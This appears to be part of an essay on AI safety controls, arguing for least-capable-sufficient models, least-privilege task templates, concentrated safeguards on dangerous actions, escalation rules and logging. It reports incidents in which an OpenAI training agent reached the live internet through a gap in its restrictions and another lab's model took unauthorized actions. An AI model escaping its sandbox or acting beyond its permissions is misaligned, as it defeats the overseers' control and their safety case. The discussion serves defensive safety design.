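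OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, had taken for granted that the model had no way to reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it ever got through. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on October 1 in offline environments.

Tighter permissions would have prevented this incident. If the training environment had not been connected to the live internet, the agent could not have reached it through a gap in the restrictions. OpenAI had already correctly decided that the agent should not have internet access, but the enforcement failed. "Tighter" here means a simpler barrier with fewer parts that can fail, which is what OpenAI chose when it resumed.

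A weaker model might not have found the gap. OpenAI could test this by putting older models in a copy of the original environment and seeing which ones got out. If only the newest did, limiting capability would have given real protection. If a much smaller model also got out, the barrier was almost entirely at fault.

Even in the favorable case, OpenAI could not have followed the principle during that run, because the purpose was to train a frontier model and no weaker model is sufficient for that. Tests of what a new model can do, including its hacking skill, also require the model itself. In August OpenAI had tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

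The principle applies better to the remaining activity that OpenAI paused, the everyday use of its most capable models with tools. The pause was a blunt form of capability minimization. For 11 days, staff who needed a model with tools presumably had to use a less capable one. If much of their work went on as usual, they had been using stronger models than that work required. OpenAI could check this by comparing what staff completed during the pause with what they complete in an ordinary two weeks.

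Anthropic took a similar step when it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training unavoidably involves the strong model, so this kind of requirement is more useful there than a rule about choosing models.

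### Concentrating safety costs on a few tasks

If the danger is concentrated in a small share of tasks, a lab can spend heavily on safety for those tasks and little on the rest. A common argument against expensive safety measures is that a lab that pays for them will lose to one that does not, but this assumes that the lab pays on every task.

If a company's agents perform a million actions a month at 1 cent each, its monthly bill is $10,000. Suppose one action in 1,000 could do catastrophic damage, and the company spends 100 times as much on each of these, for instance on several independent monitors and a more thoroughly tested model. The 1,000 dangerous actions then cost $1,000, the others cost $9,990, and the bill rises by just under 10%. If one action in 100 needed this treatment, the bill would almost double.

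The calculation depends on finding the dangerous actions. If the company's detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, nearly 11,000 actions get the expensive treatment and the bill more than doubles, to about $20,900. The company can reduce its dependence on the detector by redesigning the work. Businesses give only a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. A company could similarly route all payments through one closely watched agent.

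Capability minimization could help pay for the expensive safeguards. If a weaker model can handle the 999,000 ordinary actions at 15% of the cost, those actions cost about $1,500. The total, including the safeguards, is then about $2,500, a quarter of the original bill.

The two ideas lead to different choices for dangerous tasks. Concentrating safety measures on these tasks means giving them to the most trustworthy system available, which may well be a strong model with many checks. Choosing the weakest sufficient model might mean giving a database migration to a small model that passed a test. For such tasks, the operator should use a weaker model only if it is at least as reliable as the stronger one.

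OpenAI's September incident shows how hard the sorting can be. The agent's task was to search, and a detector that reads requests would probably have rated that as harmless. A rule based on the setting would have done better, because it would have counted any training run of a frontier model as dangerous, whatever the agent was asked to look up.

### What a workable clause would specify

A capability clause could directly follow a least-privilege clause and apply to the same unit. Silverlock attaches permissions to a task template, which a company writes once for each type of job, such as nightly reconciliation. The template could also name the approved model.

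To define a sufficient model for each template, the clause has to state the quality required, which errors count as severe, which attacks the model must resist, and how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 1,000 requests, a company needs about 3,000 representative tests with no severe errors. A model should have to pass by a safety margin, because a narrow pass may be due to luck. The company should test the whole system, including its tools and instructions, and test it again when any part changes.

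The default is the least capable model that passes and is under the absolute limits for dangerous abilities. If no model meets both conditions, a person does the job. The template should name an exact version of the model. Sotiropoulos recommends fixed versions for the outside components an agent depends on, and fixing the model's version would likewise prevent a provider's upgrade from changing its abilities before anyone has tested it.

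Some requests will need a stronger model than the default. AWS recommends granting extra permissions only for the operation that needs them and withdrawing them automatically afterwards, and a company could grant access to a stronger model on the same terms. The user or software outside the model should decide when to escalate, because a model that could trigger escalation by seeming unsure would control its own limit. Switching to a stronger model should not widen permissions. Silverlock warns that people who have to approve every step start clicking without reading, so ordinary escalations should need only a recorded reason, and a second person should approve only those that cross a danger threshold.

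Logs should show which model and version did each step, who or what selected it, why, and which permissions it had. Users should be able to see a change of model when it happens, which early Codex users could not. The software around the model has to produce the record, because an attacker who manipulates a model can also manipulate its account of what it did.

AWS suggests checking permissions every quarter. A company could review its choice of models on the same schedule, and whenever a provider releases or retires a model. To check whether a model is more capable than its tasks require, reviewers can rerun a sample of completed tasks on a weaker model, without letting it act, and compare the results. To check whether the model is not capable enough, they can examine corrections, complaints and repeated escalations. They also have to include rare, serious requests on purpose, because if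 such requests make up one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.
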